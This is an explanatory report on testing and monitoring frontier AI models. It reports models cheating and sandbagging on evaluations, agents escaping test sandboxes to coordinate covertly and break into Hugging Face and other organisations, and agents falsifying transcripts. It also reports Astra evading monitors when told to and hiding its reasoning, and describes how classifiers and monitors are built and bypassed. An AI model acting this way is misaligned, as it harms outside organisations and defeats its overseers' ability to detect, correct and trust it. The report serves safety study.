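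METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it scored these attempts. To see why, suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, fails three, and cheats on four.

| How cheating counts | Success rate in the example | METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 3 of 10, or 30% | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 3 of 6, or 50% | 71 hours |
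| As success | 7 of 10, or 70% | More than 270 hours |

The model did the same work in every row. At 30%, it fails more than half of the 16-hour tasks, so its horizon must be shorter than 16 hours. At 70%, its horizon must be longer, and the fitted curve has to extend past the longest tasks to reach the point where success drops to half. None of METR's tasks comes near 270 hours, so that estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. The curve also uses a logarithmic scale for task length, so a modest change in the success rate on long tasks can multiply the horizon several times.

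Excluding runs in which the model cheated removes data where METR has the least to spare, and it left several of the most informative long tasks with no usable runs. The 71-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, with the upper end equal to more than five years of full-time work. This method also assumes that the model would have done as well on the discarded tasks as on the others, which is wrong if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

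METR normally counts cheating as failure. This measures how much work the model completes within the rules, but it underestimates the model's ability if the model cheated on tasks it could have solved properly. Counting cheating as success mixes the skill the task was meant to test with skill at finding loopholes, which may itself be dangerous. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Even its normal method gave an interval of 5 to 40 hours.

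METR still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The inference is reasonable, but the test itself did little to support the conclusion.

When a model rarely games a test, the way gamed answers are scored has little effect on the result. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Marking them as wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

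METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved. OpenAI had caught the model cheating and hiding misconduct, so OpenAI would probably have caught something worse too. But METR warns that if a later model misbehaves much less, it may have improved or learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

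### Underperformance leaves little evidence

A careful reader can find traces of cheating, but sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, may leave only a wrong answer that looks like any other. To suspect it, a tester needs an independent reason to expect a higher score, such as better results on a similar task or with different prompts.

OpenAI says in the Astra card, as quoted by the AI news publication Transformer, that it would probably fail to catch the model if the model tried to underperform covertly. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already doing this on safety-related tasks it "doesn't like". His concern deserves attention because of his job, but it isn't a measurement.

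Sandbagging matters most when a developer relies on a low score to release a model with fewer safeguards.

### Would better tests solve the problem?

OpenAI is trying to make tests more realistic so that models can't tell they are being tested, but it has found that a new generation of models may recognise a test that seemed realistic to the previous one. A model can detect even simulations built from real, anonymised conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers.

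Li and colleagues found a similar weakness in tests that reuse real conversations by deleting the latest messages and having the new model write replacements. The original model's style still affected how test-like the conversation looked, even after the new model had replaced nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the same model family, though a developer may have few of these for a model it hasn't released.

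Another approach is to look inside the model. Anthropic has tried suppressing the internal patterns associated with being in a test, to see whether behaviour gets worse. Claude Opus 4.6 behaved modestly worse in some respects, mainly by cooperating more with misuse and harmful instructions, according to system card passages quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than it appears in tests, or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

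Anthropic repeated the experiment with Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that model's system card, reports that cooperation with misuse rose again, but misbehaviour stayed below the normal levels of two older models. This suggests that Mythos Preview's better results didn't come only from recognising tests. However, the method is imperfect, because suppressing these patterns in Opus 4.6 reduced the model's remarks about tests more than its unspoken recognition of them. Most outsiders also can't use the method on closed models.

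Such measurements are only useful if developers report what they imply. For the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic used readings of the model's internals to look for cases where awareness of a test had shaped a real choice by the model. It found them in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the company barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell how far to discount the rest of the results.

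The remaining option is to observe real use. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that nobody can rely on test environments alone. He calls for sampling a model "when it doesn't think that you're looking", as quoted in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and worked on the study of user identities, isn't convinced by sampling random interactions because "it doesn't let you anticipate new problems before they happen".

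Chiodo is right that real use shows things a test can hide. OpenAI had to compare its warnings test with records of real work to learn that the test was misleading. But Steinhardt's objection is also right, because a sample of real use contains only situations that have already arisen and will usually miss rare ones. Testers who want to learn how a model would act with a new tool or kind of attacker have to construct the situation in advance, and the model may recognise that it is a test.

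OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for failures. This partly answers Steinhardt's objection, though a model may still recognise an audit as a test. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an upcoming six-week outside review of how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and score-gaming.

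Sampling may be most useful as a check on the tests. If a model behaves the same way in a test and in similar real work, its other results on that test become more believable. But a developer can make this comparison only after the model has done real work, when it is already in use, at least inside the company.

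## Why is testing just before release too late?

By the time a model starts real work inside the company, it has already been through training and many earlier tests, often with tools that let it run code. The case for checking sooner has three steps:

1. A capable model can act on real systems while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally.
2. A check at the release date covers none of that time.
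3. The checks must therefore begin earlier.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes three dangers that testing just before release misses. Someone could steal the model, or employees could secretly misuse it. The model could also pursue unintended goals, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, made a stronger claim in July 2026. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote, quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. In his view, a smart misaligned model, one that doesn't act as its developer intends, will already do harm during training or internal tests. This was mostly a forecast when METR published its argument, but by the time Hobbhahn wrote, a case had occurred.

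### The incidents of 2026

The first case began in May, while OpenAI was training research models it never planned to release. Many of the training tasks gave agents no internet access and no way to contact each other. OpenAI's technical report describes an agent that received a spreadsheet task on 8 May but couldn't reach the files it needed. It tried and failed to break into an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on that server asking other agents for a missing file, and more notes followed. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around the same time.

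On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, an evaluation of hacking ability, and saw that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. OpenAI cut off their access and blocked the weaknesses it had found. It restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, although the leaders handling the response didn't yet know what the message board meant.

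Within a day, agents had rebuilt the board by another route and reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

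Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had worked out how to get the answers by cheating, but they assumed in their reasoning that the automatic scorer would also check their method. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the attack did not improve their scores.

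Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents only on 20 July, after an alert about activity inside its network, and disclosed its role on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The earlier warnings became public on 26 August with the technical report, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes.

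OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to examine its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

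In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation's application, then concluded that its target was real and stopped. Opus 4.7 also recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, but it carried on. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July, and neither of the two it could reach had noticed anything.

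AISI found a similar problem on 28 July. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

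| Tester | How agents reached the internet | Delay before the tester knew | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Through unknown flaws in an internal server | About nine days after the breach began | An alert about its own network, then contact with Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Through a connection left open by mistake | About three months in the earliest case | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
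| AISI | With AISI's permission | About three days | General security monitoring |

More cases have come to light since. ITPro mentions a hack of an Australian government website and links faulty test set-ups at Irregular to an incident involving Meta. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

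### How much of the argument do they support?

There is now good evidence for the first step in testing, and some in training. For example, in a training run on 13 May, an OpenAI agent used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a file. There is much less evidence for internal deployment. The breaches at Hugging Face and in Anthropic's tests involved neither model theft nor misuse by employees, so those parts of METR's argument still rest on reasoning. That reasoning is fairly strong, because employees who use a model for real work often have to give it access to real code and accounts, which it can damage without having to escape.

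One objection is that these conditions were artificial. To measure what the models could do, testers had switched off safeguards and AISI had allowed internet access. When OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in the public version of ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. Anthropic describes its own incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures.

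This reply makes the incidents weak evidence about how models behave with ordinary customers. But it doesn't help the organisations whose systems the agents entered. The artificial conditions are also a normal part of testing, because a developer has to remove some safeguards to learn what a model can do, and it does so when it knows least about the model.

The second step is almost true by definition, and the Hugging Face breach shows why it matters. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack, so no release check would have taken place. OpenAI's formal rules had a similar gap, since its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applies the company's process for assessing severe risks to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones.

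But late tests of one model can still warn developers about the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating in METR's June tests was one such warning, since the agents that went to Hugging Face a few weeks later were also trying to cheat. Developers could respond to such a finding by tightening the next model's training environment, although they couldn't use it to predict that model's new skills.

The third step follows less easily, because testing a model during training still means running it, and the breaches happened during tests. If OpenAI had only run ExploitGym earlier, the same breach might have happened earlier. The first check should therefore be whether the environment where the model will run can contain it.

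Hobbhahn's wording is also stronger than the incidents justify. They show that harm can come before release, but not that release has stopped being an important barrier. Release still exposes a model to millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it, and tests of its safeguards are most useful just before release.

### Can a test environment hold the model?

Testers run agents in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep the agents' actions from affecting anything else. Complete isolation is difficult because agents need software to do their work, and testers want to see what they could do in realistic conditions. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but it had the package server. AISI gave agents internet access because a human attacker would have it, and so that they could download tools. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it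 was too slow to revisit that judgement.

A false description of the environment can make harm more likely, as it did in Anthropic's case, where the models believed they were in a test. Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing its package would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of which systems were off limits might have prevented the incidents. AISI hadn't told its agents not to deceive people either, because it hadn't thought models with alignment training would need that instruction.

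Some of these causes are easy to fix. Testers can check every connection before a run, make sure each task has a solution, and state the limits plainly. AISI now requires a positive reason for granting internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) concludes that frontier training should have no live internet access at all. The company now places a sandbox inside a virtual machine and disconnects the whole computer cluster from the internet.

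Several barriers help most when they fail independently. Suppose each of three barriers has a 1 in 100 chance of failing during a run. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a million. If a single flaw opens all three, the chance is still 1 in 100. OpenAI's package server was one shared weakness, since agents used it both to talk to each other and to get out.

Better models are harder to contain because a cyber evaluation measures the same skill a model would need to escape from it. The test environment must withstand a model's hacking ability before anyone has measured that ability. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the new sandboxes continuously, which is a sensible precaution. But failed attacks don't prove that a sandbox is secure, and the next model may find a way out that earlier models missed.

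In September, after OpenAI had rebuilt much of its research environment, an agent got through a gap in the new internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter sandboxes and monitoring all help, but he doubts that any of them can solve the problem, because it is hard to build a secure box for "a thing that is much smarter than you."

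Chan's point is about models more capable than people, but today's failures also had more ordinary causes. AISI's agents never tried to break out of their sandbox, and Anthropic's agents used a connection that was already open. Better engineering would have prevented much of what happened in 2026, but it is less likely to be enough for a model that can find flaws faster than its developer can repair them. OpenAI no longer relies on sandboxes alone.

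Tests therefore need supervision while they run. OpenAI already had software that read the written reasoning of many models in training and internal use, but it wasn't running on the ExploitGym evaluations. When the company later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all training and evaluation in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

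Spot checks would not have been a substitute, because Anthropic found only six bad runs among 141,006. Someone who read 3,000 runs at random would have had roughly an 88% chance of finding none of them. The records must also be kept where agents can't alter them. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack. In these, agents had made it look as if they had run a different command.

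### A safety case before training continues

Engineers in other industries often have to argue in writing that a system is safe before they may operate it. This argument is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer. A test result alone isn't a safety case, because someone still has to explain why it supports the claim that the system is safe.

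*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed using safety cases for decisions to develop a model as well as to deploy it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI took up the idea for its own training in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

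The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practice and the investigation of misalignment incidents. A case for a training run would have to support at least the four claims below. The right-hand column shows how each would have fared at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

| Claim | Evidence that could support it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can't leave the test environment | Repeated attacks on it by the strongest available models | Agents combined flaws that nobody had known about |
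| If one gets out, staff will soon know | Records that monitors cover every run, and staged escapes to test them | The monitors weren't running on these evaluations |
| Staff will stop the run | Clear authority to stop it, drills, and logs of past alerts | On-call staff saw the June activity and let the run continue |
| The company has learned from earlier incidents | A finished investigation and repair for each one | A team saw warning signs in May, but the leaders responding in July didn't grasp their significance |

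A safety case written in June might well have contained a mistaken claim about the sandbox, because OpenAI had tested it and believed it worked. The other three claims would have been easier to get right. Anyone who asked for a list of unmonitored runs would have found ExploitGym on it.

Outsiders with access to logs can check whether monitoring covered every run, how quickly staff responded and whether they repaired known faults. They can also stage an escape to see who notices. But no amount of access lets them establish that a sandbox has no undiscovered flaws.

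METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack is one example of how far such checks can go. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full reasoning. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a more complete set. With this data they could reconstruct much of what the agents had done. But there was so much of it that they left most of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

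They couldn't assess OpenAI's conduct in the same way, because the events in training in May, the later break-in to the company's network and its repair plans were outside the agreed scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that OpenAI had limited the dates. METR didn't see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. The public therefore has an independent account of the attack but has to rely on OpenAI's account of the missed warnings, which matter most to a safety case.

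The embedded assessments announced in November could fill some of this gap. According to ITPro, the assessors may receive intermediate versions of models, source code, training data and access to the monitoring systems, depending on what each study needs. Apollo will also see records of flagged behaviour and how staff responded. Goodfire will study models during training, so its findings could in principle come early enough to change the run.

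OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before public release, and says it has begun using safety cases. Its own Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. None of this gives an outsider the power to stop a model at either stage. The critic thezvi isn't sure the proposed safety cases would be enough, but thinks they would put the company far ahead of present practice if it carried them out in full.

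OpenAI has since argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes OpenAI's call for common thresholds at which every developer would have to show adequate safeguards before going further. The first check would assess how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI hasn't yet specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

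## What can monitoring catch, and what does it cost?

Monitoring shows how a model behaves in real work, which no test before release can fully reproduce. But a developer pays for it every time someone uses the model, and monitoring is still new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three workshops and 87 papers for CAISI, the US government's testing centre. Companies, researchers and officials agreed that monitoring was necessary, but they lacked trusted standards for what to measure and how. The survey collects opinions and doesn't measure how well any monitor works, so most available figures come from developers.

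Developers can combine several layers of monitoring:

| Layer | What it covers | How fast it can act | What it tends to miss | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | One conversation at a time | While the model is writing | Disguised requests and topics outside the classifier's training | Computing, refusals of harmless requests |
| Review of an agent's actions | Commands, files and network connections | Before an action or soon after it | Harm that depends on facts outside the record | Computing, delay, staff on call |
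| Review of written reasoning | The plan behind an action | Often before the action | Whatever the model leaves out | Computing, perhaps some performance |
| Analysis of accounts over time | Patterns across many conversations | Days or weeks | People who ask once or change accounts | Stored personal data, investigators |
| Reports from users | Harm that someone has noticed | After the harm | Harm that nobody notices or reports | Staff to sort and investigate reports |

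### Classifiers on prompts and answers

A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories, here harmless and potentially harmful. Anthropic trained its classifiers on machine-written examples based on a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not help with. One classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and led to refusals in an additional 0.38% of 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 0.6%.

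A classifier that reads only the answer can miss harmful instructions written in code words that the prompt defines. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt and can stop the model partway through. It needed 50% more computing than the older pair, but paid testers found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt. The researchers counted a vulnerability as serious if it yielded detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

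An attacker who disguises a request to get it past the classifier may also get a much less capable model. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one disguise and to 32.3% with another. But the difference between the two results suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

### Why most alarms are false

When a classifier blocks answers automatically, its mistakes fall on users, who are refused legitimate answers. If a person reviews each alarm instead, for example before banning an account, much of the burden shifts to the developer, who has to pay for the reviews. These can be very expensive even with an accurate detector, because serious misuse is so rare that most alarms can still be false.

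Suppose that people have 100 million conversations a day with a model and that one in a million is harmful, which makes 100 harmful conversations. A detector catches 99% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones:

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 99,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000

At five minutes per alarm, review takes about 8,300 staff hours a day, or more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts. At an assumed $40 an hour, this would cost about $120 million a year. Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, so a reviewer who checks 96 a day would see a real one about once every two working weeks, and might miss it after so many false ones.

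False alarms create this workload, so catching the last 1% of harmful conversations would not change it. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in a million.

A cheaper solution is to have a slower, more accurate model reread only the flagged conversations. Suppose it recognises 95% of the harmful ones and clears 99% of the false alarms.

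| Per day | One detector | With a second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations that reach a reviewer | 99 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| False alarms that reach a reviewer | About 100,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of alarms that are real | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Review time | About 8,300 hours | About 91 hours |

The second stage saves almost 99% of the review time. It also adds little computing, because it reads only one conversation in a thousand. Even if each of its checks took 100 times as much computing as a first-stage check, the total would rise by only about 10%. But five more harmful conversations go unnoticed each day, or about 1,800 a year. A developer might accept that for spam but not for help with a biological weapon.

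The saving also depends on the two stages making different mistakes. Both models may wrongly flag the same question from a chemistry student. If the second stage clears only 80% of the false alarms, 20,000 remain, and reviewers need about 1,700 hours a day to check them.

In real use, nobody knows the detector's true catch rate. Rao and colleagues note that reliable labels for live data are often late, expensive or unavailable. In this example, the first detector misses one harmful conversation among nearly 100 million unflagged ones, so a random sample of practical size is unlikely to include it. A developer can add known harmful conversations to the traffic and count how many the detector catches, but this measures only attacks someone has already thought of.

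### What two stages cost in practice

Cunningham and colleagues built this kind of system for Anthropic's models, though theirs refuses requests automatically instead of sending them to reviewers. In an early version, the first stage cost about a third as much per exchange as the second and passed on about 10% of the traffic. If a second-stage check costs one unit, the first stage costs a third of a unit for every exchange and the second adds a tenth on average. The first stage, though cheaper per exchange, therefore made up about 77% of the total cost.

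The researchers then replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that uses the model's internal activity to score how harmful the text looks. The model has already computed that activity to write its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The judgments of a probe and a separate classifier were also less alike than those of two separate classifiers, so the two stages are less likely to make the same mistakes.

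The researchers ran the final system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage. They compared this system with the earlier ones:

| System | Computing relative to the older pair | Live queries refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million test attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
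| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The 3.5% is a share of the older system's overhead, not of the model's computing. If the older system still added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model, the new one would add less than 1%. This is a rough estimate because the researchers used the two systems on different models.

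The improvement in refusals is less clear. The paper compares its 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the older pair refused only 0.073% of live queries in the researchers' own comparison. The final system also refused slightly more than the two-stage version without a probe. At 100 million queries a day, a 0.05% rate means 50,000 refusals daily, most of them probably mistakes if real attempts are as rare as in the example above.

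The evidence that the final system protects better is also weaker than the last column suggests. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on it. At the older pair's rate, they would have found between three and four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody found an attack that drew detailed answers to all eight questions. But expert testers outside the paid programme had found such attacks on the earlier two-stage version, using automated tools and considerable effort. All the researchers worked at Anthropic, and their tests covered only weapons-related questions.

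The results still show that a developer can screen every conversation for a few well-defined dangers with little extra computing. Harm that depends on an agent's actions needs a different kind of check.

### Watching what an agent does

An agent can cause harm without writing anything that looks dangerous. The command to copy a file is the same whether the agent is making a backup or stealing data. A monitor therefore needs a record of which files the agent opens, which systems it contacts and what its user has allowed it to do.

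Software can hold each action until a check finishes, but this slows the work. If an agent takes 200 actions and each check takes two seconds, the task takes almost seven minutes longer. Checking afterwards avoids the delay but leaves time for damage. OpenAI describes monitoring as a second layer of defence, behind the model's own alignment, that must detect and contain harmful actions quickly. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, partly to expand this monitoring.

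OpenAI's monitoring of Astra covers all public use with tools. This is the clearest figure available for the share of agent traffic that a developer monitors, but it doesn't measure how many harmful actions the monitors catch, and OpenAI hasn't given a figure for the computing cost. As a rough guide, a monitor that reads everything once, at a tenth of the agent's cost per token, would add about 10% to the cost of running the agent. Participants in CAISI's workshops said long agent tasks are especially expensive to monitor.

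Incomplete records limit what a monitor can detect. Rao and colleagues describe how hard it is to collect logs from systems that run on many machines. The company that builds the model, the one that hosts it and the one that sells the finished product may each have only part of the record. For instance, the model's developer might see an agent prepare a payment without knowing whether the customer authorised it.

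People can't read all this material. At one minute each, the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face attack would take almost 1,200 hours to read. The three outside investigators had 144 hours between them over six eight-hour days. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, found the analysis they had left to AI agents "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said good methods for overseeing many agents working together were lacking.

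Greenblatt's criticism applies most directly to investigations, where someone has to reconstruct a complicated chain of events. Live monitoring is easier because it only has to detect that something is wrong.

But a monitor has to be running to catch anything, and OpenAI's was not running on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face breach. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks. They propose combining periodic audits, reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated checks of a system's behavior and configuration. An automated check could have revealed that OpenAI's monitor was not covering those evaluations.

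### Reading the model's reasoning

A model's written reasoning can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, and can help explain an otherwise ambiguous action. In Anthropic's test incidents, for example, only the reasoning showed why Mythos 5 went ahead and published its malicious package.

Monitoring a model's reasoning works only if the model writes down the thoughts that matter, and Astra does so less reliably than GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning. The decline appeared across most output lengths.

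OpenAI found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. According to Forkast, the system card lists Astra's score for this kind of control as 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such control is useful if a developer wants tidy reasoning, but it also makes the model better able to hide something when it has a reason to.

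OpenAI tested its monitors by instructing Astra to evade them. The model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra was hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI thinks this suggests the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, presumably because the model can do them without writing out many steps.

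These results show what Astra can do when told to hide, not how often it hides anything in normal use. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Its ability to hide still matters for monitoring, because if a model can conceal its reasoning, a clean record is weaker evidence that it is behaving well. An incriminating passage is still a good reason to investigate.

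Astra's "looped" architecture adds to the concern. It passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly before producing the next word, so a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. Forkast connects this design with Astra's less readable reasoning. However, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried mainly that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning.

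Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the non-profit AI Futures Project, asked OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. One reason for a shared standard is that a developer that keeps its models' reasoning readable may give an advantage to competitors that don't. Rao and colleagues cite research that predicts a "monitorability tax", under which the developer may have to accept a slightly weaker model or higher running costs.

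Apollo Research will examine part of the problem as one of OpenAI's embedded evaluators. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will assess four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. Six people will spend four months on the assessment. Their findings should be more informative than OpenAI's own summary, but models released later may reason differently again.

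### Accounts over time and reports from users

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations. A person might ask for one harmless-looking part of a dangerous procedure each day, so that no single exchange contains enough evidence for a classifier to flag it. Analysing all of the account's conversations together can reveal the pattern.

It can also reduce false alarms. If ten million ordinary users each have 100 conversations a month, a detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of those conversations produces a million false alarms a month. But if the errors are independent, only about 1,500 users will have three or more. Someone who makes ten harmful requests would almost certainly reach the same threshold if the detector catches 99% of them. Investigators could then start with about 1,500 accounts instead of a million conversations.

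In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A toxicologist who asks about poisons every working day will soon trigger more than three. Rao and colleagues note that Clio, a tool Anthropic uses to study patterns in conversations, can't determine with certainty what a user intends. The threshold also misses people who get what they want in one attempt or who open a new account for each attempt. If a company connects its own product to a model, thousands of people may appear to the model's developer as a single customer.

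A developer can restrict a suspicious account without closing it. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, including requests for information that has both harmless and harmful uses. This limits the damage when the flag is right, but a toxicologist flagged by mistake gets a less useful product and may never learn why.

User reports can cover harms that no automated monitor was designed to find, such as bad advice that sounded reasonable. They need little computing, but they usually arrive after the harm, and users have little reason to make them. Participants in CAISI's workshops expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were already unhappy. Other users may not know that they can report a problem, or may find it too much work.

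When someone reports a problem, it isn't always clear who should deal with it. Rao and colleagues found confusion over where to report a model's bad behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Incident databases use different criteria, and many of their cases come from news coverage. The number of reports is therefore a poor guide to which of two developers has safer models, and the one with more reports may simply have made reporting easier.

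A good reporting system would still miss some harms. A model that gives slightly worse advice to one group of people may harm thousands of them without any one person being able to tell. Victims may not notice even a break-in, as Anthropic's test incidents showed. A developer that is legally required to report serious incidents can report only those it knows about.

### Private conversations and open models

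Better monitoring usually means reading more of what people write, and people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and employers' secrets. Removing names doesn't fully protect their privacy. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that timestamps and details of an agent's activity could be enough to identify the user. Summaries of many conversations protect people better, but they lose the detail an investigator needs to understand a single case.

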